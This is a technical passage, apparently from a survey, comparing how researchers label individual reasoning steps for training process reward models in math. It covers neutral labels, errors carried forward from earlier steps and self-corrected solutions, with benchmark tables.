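1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a step is labelled good if at least one completion from it reaches the correct answer, and each completion has a 10% chance of doing so. The step then has a 34% chance of being labelled good with four completions, 57% with eight, 81% with sixteen and 99.9% with sixty-four. The label changes from probably bad to almost certainly good, even though the step and the completer stay the same.

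The soft label does not drift in this way, but it is noisy when N is small. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 0.18 for p = 0.5 and N = 8. About one in seven such steps would get a label of 0.25 or lower by chance. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues) identifies this sampling error as a common obstacle for evaluators trained to predict success.

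The method doesn't require a person to judge each step, so it also works on steps that people can't read. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) applies both formulas to a model that reasons in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. The model produces six vectors per solution, and each one counts as a step. A person couldn't call such a vector true or false, but a program can still count how many completions from it succeed. However, the method depends on an answer key, so in this form it can't label the steps of a proof that has no final answer to check.

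### Four hard cases under each definition

The equation x² + x = 0, in its original version, can serve as the missing case in a comparison of all six definitions. The other three cases need an example each:

- **True claim without proof:** a solution states, with no reason given, that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n.
- **False side remark:** a solution mentions that 91 is prime, although 91 = 7 × 13, and never uses the remark.
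- **Valid move into a dead end:** a solution integrates xeˣ by parts with the two factors in the wrong roles. This gives ∫xeˣ dx = ½x²eˣ − ½∫x²eˣ dx, which is true but leaves a harder integral than the original.

| Definition | True claim without proof | Missing case | False side remark | Valid move into a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Passes | Answer fails | Fails | Unclear |
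| PRM800K | Passes only if quick to check | Answer fails | Fails | Passes unless the dead end is immediately obvious |
| ProcessBench | Unclear; depends on whether proof was necessary | Fails, but no rule for which step | Fails | Probably passes |
| Hard2Verify | Fails, unless it is an established result used correctly | Answer fails | Fails | Passes |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Passes | Answer fails | Fails | Passes |
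| Sampled completions | Usually passes | Answer fails; division depends on the completer | Usually passes | Depends on the completer |

The false side remark is an error under the human definitions but not under the automatic one, because completions still reach the right answer after it. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to record every error "no matter how minor", and Lightman and colleagues wanted a −1 for any step with a wrong statement in it, even if the rest was correct. Lightman and colleagues also advised annotators to focus on substance and not on nitpicks, so some may have let a remark like this pass.

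Whether false side remarks count as errors affects published error rates. Yeadon and colleagues counted them and found a false step in 16% of physics solutions with correct answers. If they had ignored these remarks, the share would have been 11%, assuming none of the seven solutions flagged for one contained a later false step.

Two annotators can follow the PRM800K instructions correctly and still label the claim about n⁵ − n differently. Someone who knows some number theory can confirm it in their head, because the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6 and Fermat's little theorem gives divisibility by 5. An annotator who needs pencil and paper to check it should label it −1.

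The dead end shows a gap in the definition Uesato and colleagues used. The equation is true, so it never strictly prevents the model from finding the integral. The model could ignore it and start again, but the definition leaves unclear whether that counts as undoing the step. This probably mattered little for grade-school word problems, which seldom offer a valid move that leads nowhere, but such moves are common in harder mathematics.

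Under the PRM800K instructions, a step in the wrong direction can still count as good if a smart person might reasonably try it, because the researchers wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts. Steps that are true but only repeat something or make no progress get the neutral label, which the next section covers.

### How evaluators trained on these labels compare

These are the balanced F1 scores, by collection, behind the ProcessBench averages that Zheng and colleagues reported for PRMs built on the two kinds of label.

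| PRM | Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Completions | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral, 8B | Completions | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek, 8B | Completions | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Human annotators | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The PRM trained on human labels scores highest on every collection, and its score falls less as the problems get harder. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH it loses about a third of its score, while the Math-Shepherd model loses half and the other two lose more than half. Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons. Labels from completions depend on the model that wrote the completions, so they may transfer poorly to solutions by other models. Wrong steps also often lead to right answers, especially on hard problems such as those in Omni-MATH.

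Apart from the difference in underlying models, the test favours human labels by design. Its answer key records what experts consider an error, whereas a PRM trained on completions learns to predict whether a solution will succeed. A low score shows that success is a poor substitute for correctness, but such a PRM could still be good at choosing which partial solution to continue. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* similarly describes labels derived from final answers as only a complement to labels of step correctness.

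On easy problems, it may hardly matter whether people label the steps or the labels come from the final answer. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on GSM8K by giving every step in a solution the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. This amounts to using a single completion per step. To their surprise, the model's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on.

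Uesato and colleagues then used reward models to choose among 96 solutions per problem. Among the chosen solutions with a correct answer, 4.4% contained a reasoning error when the reward model was trained on final answers, compared with 3.5% when it was trained on human step labels. The uncertainty in both figures is much larger than this difference. Uesato and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to this dataset, and the ProcessBench results suggest that it is. On grade-school problems, solutions with a correct answer rarely contain a wrong step, so the two kinds of label mostly agree.

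Later work has tried to remove the worst automatic labels while keeping the low cost of automatic labeling. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines sampled completions with a language model's judgments of the steps. Consensus filtering, which keeps examples where the two sources agree, removes many cases in which a false step happened to lead to the right answer. The project's largest PRM, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, while the PRM with human labels averaged 56.5. The labels can't account for the whole difference, because the 72-billion-parameter PRM is about ten times larger. Size alone does not explain the result either, since Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model of the same size prompted as a critic, scored 61.2.

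*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, still finds that automatic step labels can be worse than the judgments of people and language models, and that consensus filtering can make them more reliable. Gan and colleagues instead train on human step labels from PRM800K and apply the final-answer label only to the solution's final state, so an early step doesn't automatically count as correct because the answer was. Their PRM improved on the Qwen PRMs by an average of 5.6% when it guided a search for solutions. This result measures how useful the scores are for search, not how well the PRM locates errors.

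The 72-billion-parameter PRM did much worse on Hard2Verify, with a balanced F1 of 37.3 for finding the first error. When it judged every step, it accepted 89.5% of the correct ones but caught only 22.1% of the incorrect ones. The stricter definition is only one possible cause, because Hard2Verify also has harder problems and solutions written by stronger models. Hard2Verify also counts a valid step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, which lowers the score of any evaluator that judges such steps on their own reasoning. Researchers can change a critic model's definition of an error by rewriting its prompt, but a PRM's definition comes from its training labels, so changing it usually means labelling new data or training the model again.

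## The neutral label and correct steps that add nothing

A step can be true and still bring the solution no closer to an answer. A model may restate the problem, repeat an earlier line or remark that the arithmetic looks easy. An annotator with only two labels must mark such a step either correct, like the steps that advance the solution, or incorrect, like the mistakes. PRM800K's neutral label, stored as 0, gives annotators a third option, and several later projects adopted something similar. The projects define the label differently, and even the documents that introduced it are inconsistent.

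### Great, Okay, Bad and Unsure

The instructions that Lightman and colleagues published with PRM800K give annotators four options for each step: Great, Okay, Bad and Unsure. The dataset stores the first three as +1, 0 and −1.

A Great step must be "insightful" as well as acceptable, but any reasonable attempt counts as insightful. An Okay step is acceptable but is redundant, stalls or adds nothing of value, for example by repeating a fact, offering encouragement or complaining that the problem is hard. Bad covers the errors and hard-to-verify steps described in the previous section, as well as steps that send the solution in circles, even if they contain nothing false. Unsure is for anything the instructions don't cover. The researchers planned to review those steps and update the instructions. The released data include a flag for steps that annotators didn't know how to label, but annotators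 rarely used it.

The boundary between Great and Okay is loose. In a problem about n!, a model might write n! = 1 × 2 × … × n. An annotator could call this Great, because a solution has to start by recalling what n! is, or Okay, because everyone knows it. A step that makes a tiny amount of progress can also get either label, depending on the context and the other candidate steps the annotator sees. A strong alternative could therefore lower the same step from Great to Okay. According to the instructions, annotators didn't have to be "100% systematic" about such cases.

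Some labels for the 20! problem are debatable. The annotator gave a 0 to the plan to factor both numbers into primes, but the instructions count setting a direction as a contribution, so +1 would also be defensible. One of the alternative third steps also got a 0, though it pointed out that a factorial is divisible by every prime up to its input, which identifies all the primes to look for in 20!.

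### When a useful list starts to stall

The longest example in the instructions is about finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A natural way to start is to write out small powers of 2 and look for a pattern.

| Steps | Last digits | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹ = 2 to 2⁵ = 32 | 2, 4, 8, 6, 2 | Great |
| 2⁶ = 64 to 2⁹ = 512 | 4, 8, 6, 2 | Great or Okay |
| 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the next few | 4, 8, 6, … | Okay |

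The first lines of the list of powers are Great because they help the reader understand the problem. A list that goes on too long delays the important observation that the last digits repeat every four powers. Since 10,000 is a multiple of 4, 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ends in the same digit as 2⁴, which is 6. Annotators are told to switch from Great to Okay at some point, with anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ suggested as reasonable. A much longer list could become Bad, because another rule covers repetitive patterns that should obviously stop.

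Strictly speaking, 2⁵ is enough to establish the pattern. The last digit of each power determines the last digit of the next, so once 2 returns, the whole cycle must repeat. The extra allowance makes sense for a human reader, who may want to see the cycle again before trusting it. But it means the change from Great to Okay depends on when the annotator thinks the model should have noticed the pattern.

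Suppose a solution lists the powers up to 2¹⁰, states the pattern and then gives the answer, for a total of twelve steps. An annotator who labels the powers neutral from 2⁶ onward gives the other seven steps a +1, while one who waits until 2¹⁰ gives eleven steps a +1. The share of positive steps is 58% for the first annotator and 92% for the second, although both followed the instructions and neither found a mistake. If neutral steps count as correct, the share of correct steps is 100% for both.

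### Inconsistent definitions of neutral

The paper by Lightman and colleagues defines the neutral label differently in its main text and in an appendix. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, and a neutral label indicates ambiguity. A step may be neutral because it is "subtly misleading" or because it is a poor suggestion that is technically still valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution.

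Both descriptions leave some cases open, but they clearly lead to different labels:

| Kind of step | Main text | Appendix | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an earlier line | Positive, if repeating it is reasonable | Neutral | Okay |
| Reasonable attempt in the wrong direction | Positive | Neutral, unless a failed attempt counts as progress | Great |
| True but subtly misleading | Neutral | Depends on whether it is "reasonable" | Great or Okay |
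| Poor suggestion that is technically valid | Neutral | Negative if unreasonable | Bad if unreasonable for the problem |

Two solutions in the paper help explain the middle rows. The problem is to find an odd number t between 0 and 23 such that t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. One solution correctly reduces this to finding a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2. It tries 3, which fails because its square is 9, and then 5, which works because its square is 25. The instructions allow a Great for the failed attempt because trying small numbers is reasonable. Under the appendix's definition, the label depends on whether ruling out one number counts as progress.

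The other solution replaces t + 2 with t − 21, which is allowed because the two differ by 23. The model then writes that the new expression, t(t − 21), "looks simpler" because it is a difference of two multiples of t. The expression is such a difference, t² − 21t, but it is no simpler. In the next step, the model tries to factor out t and wrongly turns t(t − 21) into t(1 − 21). The comment about simplicity contains no false equation, but it makes the false one that follows easier to accept. Lightman and colleagues call the justification strange and note that their PRM did not flag it. This kind of step seems to fit the main text's definition of neutral.

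The instructions also allow an Okay for a confusing step, such as the division by x in the x² + x = 0 example, so annotators could use a 0 for either a harmless repetition or a step that might mislead. The instructions are the best guide to what the labels mean because annotators worked from them. Someone who read only the main text might take every 0 as a sign of doubt, even where the annotator was certain that the step was true but thought it added nothing.

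### Neutral steps when ranking whole solutions

Lightman and colleagues included the neutral label partly to postpone a decision. They could collect the labels first and decide later whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative. Their PRM predicts a probability for each of the three labels, so they could calculate a step's score in two ways:

neutral counted as positive: step score = p(+1) + p(0)

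neutral counted as negative: step score = p(+1)

They then combined the step scores into a score for the whole solution, using either their product or the lowest one. For each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM chose the best of up to 1,860 solutions. These are the shares of problems for which the chosen solution had the right answer:

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counted as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
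| Neutral counted as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The largest difference is 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500. Counting neutral steps as positive led to four more correct solutions when the step scores were multiplied, but one fewer when the lowest step score was used. Lightman and colleagues considered the differences minor and used the best-scoring combination in the rest of their work.

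An invented example can show how the choice affects individual solutions. Suppose a PRM gives these probabilities:

| Step | p(+1) | p(0) | p(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful step | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Restatement | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Wrong step | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Three solutions made of these steps would get the following scores:

| Solution | Product, neutral positive | Lowest, neutral positive | Product, neutral negative | Lowest, neutral negative |
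|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten useful steps | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Ten useful steps and three restatements | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.016 | 0.30 |
| Nine useful steps and one wrong step | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.063 | 0.10 |

When neutral steps count as negative, every restatement lowers the product, which is already slightly biased against long solutions. The padded solution then ranks below the one with a real mistake. This may be why the product did slightly worse with neutral counted as negative, though a difference of four problems is too small to tell.

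The concise solution comes first in all four columns, which suggests why the choice made so little difference overall. Among 1,860 attempts at a problem, there is often a sound solution with little padding. If most attempts open with similar restatements, the penalty affects them about equally. Even when the PRM prefers a different solution, the result changes only if the final answer does, so choosing a padded correct solution over a concise one doesn't change the result in this test.

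The similar ranking results don't mean that researchers can treat neutral steps either way when they test evaluators on single steps, because each neutral step then counts as a separate item. The three labelled steps in the 20! problem were marked 0, 0 and −1. If neutral counts as positive, two of the steps are correct and the first error is in step 3. If neutral counts as negative, none are correct and the first error is in step 1, even though that step only states the aim. An evaluator that named step 3 would be right only under the first rule.

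Counting neutral as positive is better for finding errors, because stating the aim of a problem is not a mistake. Lightman and colleagues effectively did this when they used their large PRM to label steps for training smaller models. They treated a step as incorrect only if the large PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%.

### Neutral steps when choosing what to write next

Neutral steps matter more when an evaluator or annotator guides a solution while the model is still writing it. Lightman and colleagues collected about 5% of their labels this way, in the first phase of their project. Annotators rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". In the second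 phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance.

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) contains the most direct test of how to count useless steps. Yu, Gao and Wang had GPT-4 label the steps of GSM8K solutions as correct, incorrect or "unnecessary", meaning logically valid but no help in solving the problem. They then trained two PRMs on the same solutions, with unnecessary steps labeled correct for one and incorrect for the other. The two sets of labels matched 98.6% of the time.

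The researchers tested both PRMs on ranking 100 finished solutions and on guiding a search. In the search, the model, Llama2-7B, wrote 100 candidate partial solutions at each step, the PRM kept the best ones, and the model continued from those. They ran the same comparison on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four given numbers, using each once.

| Problems | Task | Unhelpful steps count as correct | Unhelpful steps count as incorrect |
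|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Rank 100 finished solutions | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| GSM8K | Search, keep 25 of 100 | 72.1% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K | Search, keep 1 of 100 | 67.0% | 71.4% |
| Game of 24 | Rank 100 finished solutions | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Game of 24 | Search, keep 25 of 100 | 76.7% | 94.7% |
| Game of 24 | Search, keep 1 of 100 | 4.7% | 84.3% |

On GSM8K, the two PRMs rank finished solutions almost equally well, with a difference within the variation between runs. In the search, the PRM that rejects unnecessary steps does better by 2.8 points when the search keeps 25 candidates and by 4.4 points when it keeps only one. This is a sizeable effect for such a small change in the labels. But the evidence is limited to one small model and easy problems, and the reported variation comes from repeating the search, not the training.

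The Game of 24 results are much more dramatic, but they concern a different kind of unhelpful step. A program labeled the steps using rules. For one PRM, a step was correct if its arithmetic was right and it used only available numbers. For the other, the step also had to belong to a known solution. The two sets of labels matched only 56.9% of the time.

In the Game of 24, a player who starts with 1, 2, 3 and 4 can correctly compute 4 − 3 = 1, but this leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make 24. A PRM that checks only the arithmetic would accept the step, and the player can't undo it because the 3 and 4 are gone. In a written solution, an unnecessary line uses up nothing, so the model can continue from the facts it already had. The Game of 24 is therefore a better example of dead ends than of redundancy.

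Yu and colleagues also showed that a program can provide information about usefulness without anyone labelling steps. They trained a third model only on whether each solution's final answer was right, and had it predict this result from every partial solution. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimizes the sum of (score − y)². For a given partial solution, the best score is the average of y over the solutions that start that way:

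best score = solutions with this beginning that end correctly / all solutions with this beginning

This is an estimate of the chance of success, much like the soft label from sampled completions. When the search kept 25 of 100 candidates, this model solved 73.1% of the GSM8K problems, between the results of the two PRMs, and 98.3% of the Game of 24 puzzles, more than either PRM.

### Useless steps in other labelling schemes

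Other projects have treated useless steps as acceptable, as a kind of error, or as a separate matter from correctness. Yeadon and colleagues use the simplest rule, which counts an irrelevant statement as an error if and only if it is false. Their annotators didn't need a neutral label because they only had to find the first false step.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept three categories in its instructions but not in its data. It used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to check solutions to multiple-choice questions in fourteen fields, including law and biology. The prompt defined GOOD, OK and BAD steps much as the PRM800K instructions did, with OK for steps that are correct but redundant or make only partial progress. But it asked the model only for the first BAD step, and every step before that was labelled 1 in the training data, whether GOOD or OK. The OK category was still useful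 as an instruction not to reject a step just for being redundant.

The definitions probably helped, but Zeng and colleagues removed them from the prompt together with the correct answer, so their test can't separate the two effects. The researchers checked labels by hand for solutions to 30 questions. Among solutions labeled entirely correct with the full prompt, they agreed with the label 83% of the time. Agreement on these solutions fell to 7% with the shorter prompt, so most of the solutions that the researchers considered sound must have been rejected.

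The PRM800K instructions label a step Bad if it leads to an "immediately obvious" dead end, but the newer prompt drops that qualifier and lists all dead ends as BAD. The newer prompt also allows a logical approach to be GOOD even if it goes in the wrong direction, so a reasonable attempt that fails seems to fit both categories.

*WizardMath* (2023) used GPT-4 to label steps as 1, 0 or −1. Its prompt combines the different meanings of neutral by assigning 0 to a step that is ambiguous, meaningless, subtly misleading or unhelpful. It also assigns −1 to any step that leads to a wrong final answer, so the labels depend partly on the outcome. The PRM's training formula has only two values, 1 for a correct step and 0 otherwise, and the paper doesn't specify which one a neutral step gets.

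The printed examples suggest that GPT-4 did not apply this scheme consistently. In a problem about rent, it gave a 1 to the line "Calculate the cost of the new apartment", which only introduces the next calculation. The first step in a solution for cos 120° was to find a right triangle with a 120° angle, which is impossible. GPT-4 gave that step a 0 but gave a −1 to the next step, which was to visualize the same triangle. Later, it gave a 1 to a false definition of cosine as the opposite side divided by the hypotenuse, then criticized the next step for using that definition.

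Some prompts treat uselessness as a kind of error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024), GPT-4-turbo had to explain why certain steps were labeled "false". The reasons it could give included calculation errors, logical errors and "useless step", meaning a step that doesn't help deduce the final answer. A critic model trained on such explanations could report a true but redundant line as a mistake, which would count as a false alarm under the physics rule.

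Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for an annotation tool, defines each label entirely by the step's effect. A correct step helped, an incorrect step hurt, and a neutral step did neither. The documentation describes its three labels as matching the PRM800K convention, but only the numeric values match. A false side remark that affects nothing would be neutral under these definitions and −1 in PRM800K. A stored 0 is also easy to misread, because its meaning depends on the tool's mode. In the default mode, which has no neutral label, 0 means that the annotator hasn't judged the step. When the neutral label is turned on, 0 means that the annotator judged the step neutral, and an unjudged step is stored as null.

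Another approach is to score correctness and usefulness separately. The labelling prompt in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) asks for three scores of 0 or 1 for each step:

- **Mathematical logic:** whether the step is valid on its own.
- **Consistency:** whether it fits the earlier steps and the conditions of the problem.
- **Simplicity and optimality:** whether it is an efficient next step.

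A redundant statement can pass on logic and consistency and fail only on simplicity. But a step can also fail on simplicity because it is circular, its purpose is unclear, or its idea is not close to the best approach. The last condition is much stricter than the PRM800K instructions. Under that condition, listing powers of 2 might fail from the first line if the annotator knew a faster method. ReasonEval, an evaluator for mathematical reasoning, separates validity from redundancy more cleanly by giving each step a score for each. ROSCOE, a set of measures for written reasoning, has a separate question about repetition.

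### One scale or two questions

The main objection to a single scale is that it combines two questions: whether a step is true and whether it helps. The problem about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ can provide an example of each combination, with the labels that the PRM800K instructions would give:

| | Helps find the last digit | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The last digits repeat every four powers": +1 | "2¹³ = 8,192, which ends in 2", after a long list: 0 |
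| **False** | "They repeat every four powers, and 10,000 ÷ 4 = 2,400": −1 | "2¹⁰ is exactly 1,000", never used again: −1 |

The statement with 2,400 contains the central idea of the solution. The quotient should be 2,500, but the answer is still 6 because it depends only on there being no remainder. The remark about 2¹⁰ contributes nothing. Both get the same label, so someone who wanted to train a model to have good ideas could not use the label to tell them apart.

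A single scale also makes it easy to treat the labels as quantities. If a researcher averages them, a solution with five useful steps and five wrong ones gets a 0, and so does a solution that restates the problem ten times. But the instructions don't imply that a useless step is halfway between a useful one and a mistake.

Usefulness is also harder to judge than truth. An annotator can check that 2⁷ = 128 without knowing how the solution continues, but the line's usefulness depends on what the reader already knows and what other methods are available. Yu and colleagues point out that asking annotators to judge each step's contribution as well as its correctness adds work to an already expensive task.

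A second question for every step in PRM800K would have added a great deal of work, which is a good reason to keep one scale. Extra questions can also be uninformative. In their pilot, Yeadon and colleagues asked annotators to judge the coherence of solutions as well as their correctness, but dropped the coherence question because annotators gave the same rating in 92.2% of 103 judgments. Coherence isn't the same as usefulness, but the result is a reason to test a second question on a small sample first.

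The single scale also loses less information than it appears to from the table. Annotators for most of PRM800K stopped at the first −1, so they would seldom have needed to say whether a false step was useful. For the steps before it, choosing among the three labels means deciding whether the step is acceptable and, if so, whether it makes progress. Researchers can combine 0 and +1 if they care only about errors, or keep them separate if they are guiding a search.

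This works only if every neutral step is acceptable. If annotators also use 0 for steps they suspect are misleading, combining 0 with +1 hides those doubts, and combining it with −1 counts harmless repetitions as errors. The scheme would therefore work best if it used the appendix's definition of neutral and sent doubtful steps to Unsure. It should also state that a reasonable attempt counts as progress even if it fails, since the appendix leaves this open.

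## Steps after the first error, repaired mistakes and abandoned attempts

Zheng and colleagues give an example of a step that is hard to label. A solution has x = 2 where the correct value is 3, and the following steps apply valid algebra to the wrong value. An annotator could defend labeling those steps correct because the algebra is valid, or incorrect because the results are false.

Annotators have three main ways to treat such steps. To see how they differ, suppose that 2x + 1 = 7 and 3y = 12, and the task is to find x² + y. The right answer is 9 + 4 = 13.

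| Step | Content | Stop at the first error | Reject whatever depends on it | Judge each step from its premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x = 6 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | x = 2 | Wrong | Wrong | New error |
| 3 | x² = 4 | No label | Wrong | Carried-forward error |
| 4 | y = 4 | No label | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | x² + y = 4 + 4 = 9 | No label | Wrong | New error |

Step 3 applies valid algebra to a wrong value, and step 4 doesn't use x. Step 5 uses the wrong value and also adds 4 and 4 incorrectly.

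Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so step 4 would also be incorrect under their scheme. The share of correct steps would be 20%. The share rises to 40% if annotators reject only the steps that depend on the mistake, and to 60% if they also accept carried-forward errors as valid reasoning.

### Stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error partly to limit the annotators' work. When a problem has no easily checked final answer, an annotator judges a solution by checking its steps until one is wrong or all have passed. Marking the first error therefore takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, and labelling the remaining steps would add to that work.

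"Let's Verify Step by Step" labels steps only up to the first error, partly to allow a fair comparison with labels based only on the final answer. For a correct solution, both kinds of label imply that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. Labeling later steps would have given the step labels a larger information advantage, making it harder to tell why they worked better.

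Zheng and colleagues had a different reason, that the labels would be debatable. Their experts had to agree on a single answer for each solution, and could hardly do so for steps whose correctness depends on how one reads the question.

The main drawback of stopping at the first error is that much of the text goes unlabelled, so the labels don't show what the model did well or badly after that point. In ProcessBench, many first errors fall in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, while solutions with errors average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 6.8 on MATH. On the two Olympiad-level collections, many fall between the second and sixth steps of solutions that average almost nine steps.

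Stopping early also limits how other researchers can use the data. When Zheng and colleagues looked for existing test sets with labelled errors, they counted only 90 usable solutions in PRM800K's test data. These came from the small first phase, because second-phase solutions all end at the first wrong step.

### Rejecting everything that depends on the error

Pandit and colleagues told the Hard2Verify annotators not to give credit for errors carried forward. In an example from their instructions, step 1 wrongly states that 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. The addition in step 2 is right, but the annotator must still mark the step incorrect because it builds on step 1. As in Olympiad marking, a solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks.

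This rule suits proofs because each step in a proof is supposed to establish something, and a step that relies on a false result establishes nothing, however careful its algebra. Steps that don't rely on the mistake can still pass, so an early error doesn't necessarily make every later step fail. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps passed, even though only 4 of its 72 solutions were free of errors.

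To apply the rule, an annotator has to work out what each later step depends on. This is easy in the example with x and y, but a long proof may use an early lemma without mentioning it. The rule can also require annotators to reject true statements. If the model had written "x is prime" after finding x = 2, the statement would be true, because the correct value, 3, is also prime. The annotator would still have to reject it, because under the instructions a step fails if it is based "in any way" on an incorrect one.

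A single label of "incorrect" also doesn't show how many mistakes the model made. Steps 3 and 5 in the table get the same label, although only step 5 contains a new mistake. This can mislead researchers who test an evaluator by counting labels. Suppose a proof has one false lemma and six later steps that use it. An evaluator that misses the error in the lemma will probably accept all seven steps. One that catches it can reject all seven by tracing which steps depend on the lemma, so the seven labels mostly measure whether the evaluator caught that one error.

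The prompts for critic models in Hard2Verify included the rule that a step based on an earlier error is incorrect. A PRM receives no such instruction. If its training labels ended at the first error, they included no examples of carried-forward errors labeled correct or incorrect.

### Judging each step from its premises

A third approach separates new mistakes from inherited ones. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, first link each step to its premises, which are the earlier steps it relies on. A set of premises must meet two conditions:

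- **Verifiability:** a reader can check the step using only these premises.
- **Minimality:** if any one of them is removed, the reader can no longer check the step.

In the invented problem, step 3 has step 2 as its premise, and step 5 has steps 3 and 4 as its premises. Step 4 has no premises because it comes straight from the problem.

A language model then looks for new errors. It checks the calculation in each step on its own, and checks the step's logic against its premises without seeing the rest of the solution. A program then follows the links to find every step that passed both checks but has a faulty premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call these steps accumulation errors, which are the same as carried-forward errors.

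They compared this with a simpler method, which gave the model the whole solution so far and had it label the current step. The table gives the share of each kind of step that two models labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Model | What it saw | Correct steps | New errors | Carried-forward errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
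| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises it had identified | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | Whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises it had identified | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The models almost never identified carried-forward errors when they had to choose the label themselves. The large improvement with the second method is probably partly because the model only has to find new errors and the program does the rest. The result is therefore good evidence that explicit links help, but weaker evidence that the models got better at identifying carried-forward errors.

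The method also produced more false alarms. On MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%. Both models are now old, and the reference labels came from a third model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 of its annotations by hand and found problems with the error labels in five.

Finding the premises is a separate task. Mukherjee and colleagues got better results by asking a model for all the premises of a step at once than by asking about each earlier step separately. When asked separately, the models tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly. The researchers consider an extra premise fairly harmless because a reader can still check the step, but it can change the label if it is wrong. If a model listed x = 2 as a premise of y = 4, the program would label step 4 a carried-forward error.

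*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) goes further and judges the premise and conclusion of each step separately. It studies small open models' solutions to altered versions of well-known logic puzzles, and treats each sentence as a step. In its scheme, a "cascading error" is a false premise taken from an earlier conclusion, and a "consequential error" is a conclusion that is wrong because its premise was. The step x² = 4 has both. A true conclusion from flawed premises is called "fortuitous correctness", which would cover the remark that x is prime. Fewer than 6% of steps were in this category.

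Cascading errors made up 17–20% of the errors in premises, depending on the model. Premises with too little evidence, unsupported assumptions and misread clues were each about as common or more so. This suggests that a model that goes wrong on these puzzles often keeps making new mistakes, which a first-error label would miss. The percentages are rough, because the analysis covered 50 solutions and the GPT-4o classifier built for it agreed with human annotators 71% of the time.

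### Solutions that correct themselves

All three approaches become harder to apply when the model corrects its own mistake. Suppose the solution above instead continued after x² = 4 with "Wait, half of 6 is 3, so x = 3," then found x² = 9 and gave the right answer, 13. The first error is still x = 2, and Uesato and colleagues' scheme would count the correction as incorrect.

Models trained to reason at length do this often. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" in the solutions of a small Qwen model they had trained to reason at length. The average rose from 2.5 per solution on GSM8K to 12.0 on AIME 2024, a difficult American competition. They argue that PRMs trained on labels up to the first error are poorly suited to such text, because their training includes no examples of a model recovering from an error.

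To test this, they divided solutions with correct final answers into those in which every step was correct and those in which the model had made a mistake and corrected it. The table gives the share of each set that three PRMs accepted as correct.

| PRM | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

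These rejections are correct under the first-error rule, because a solution with a corrected mistake still contains an error. But someone who uses a PRM to choose among solutions will usually want to keep such a solution if its result is sound.

Yang and colleagues therefore labelled the steps after a mistake using two new rules:

- **Error propagation:** a step is incorrect if it builds on earlier incorrect steps without correcting them or starting a new approach.
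- **Error cessation:** a step is correct if it corrects the earlier mistake or introduces a new approach that is free of errors.

In the corrected solution, x = 2 and x² = 4 are incorrect, and the steps from "Wait" onward are correct. The rules work well here, but they don't cover y = 4 in the original version, which doesn't build on the mistake, correct it, or start a new approach to finding x. A rule based on premises would accept that step.

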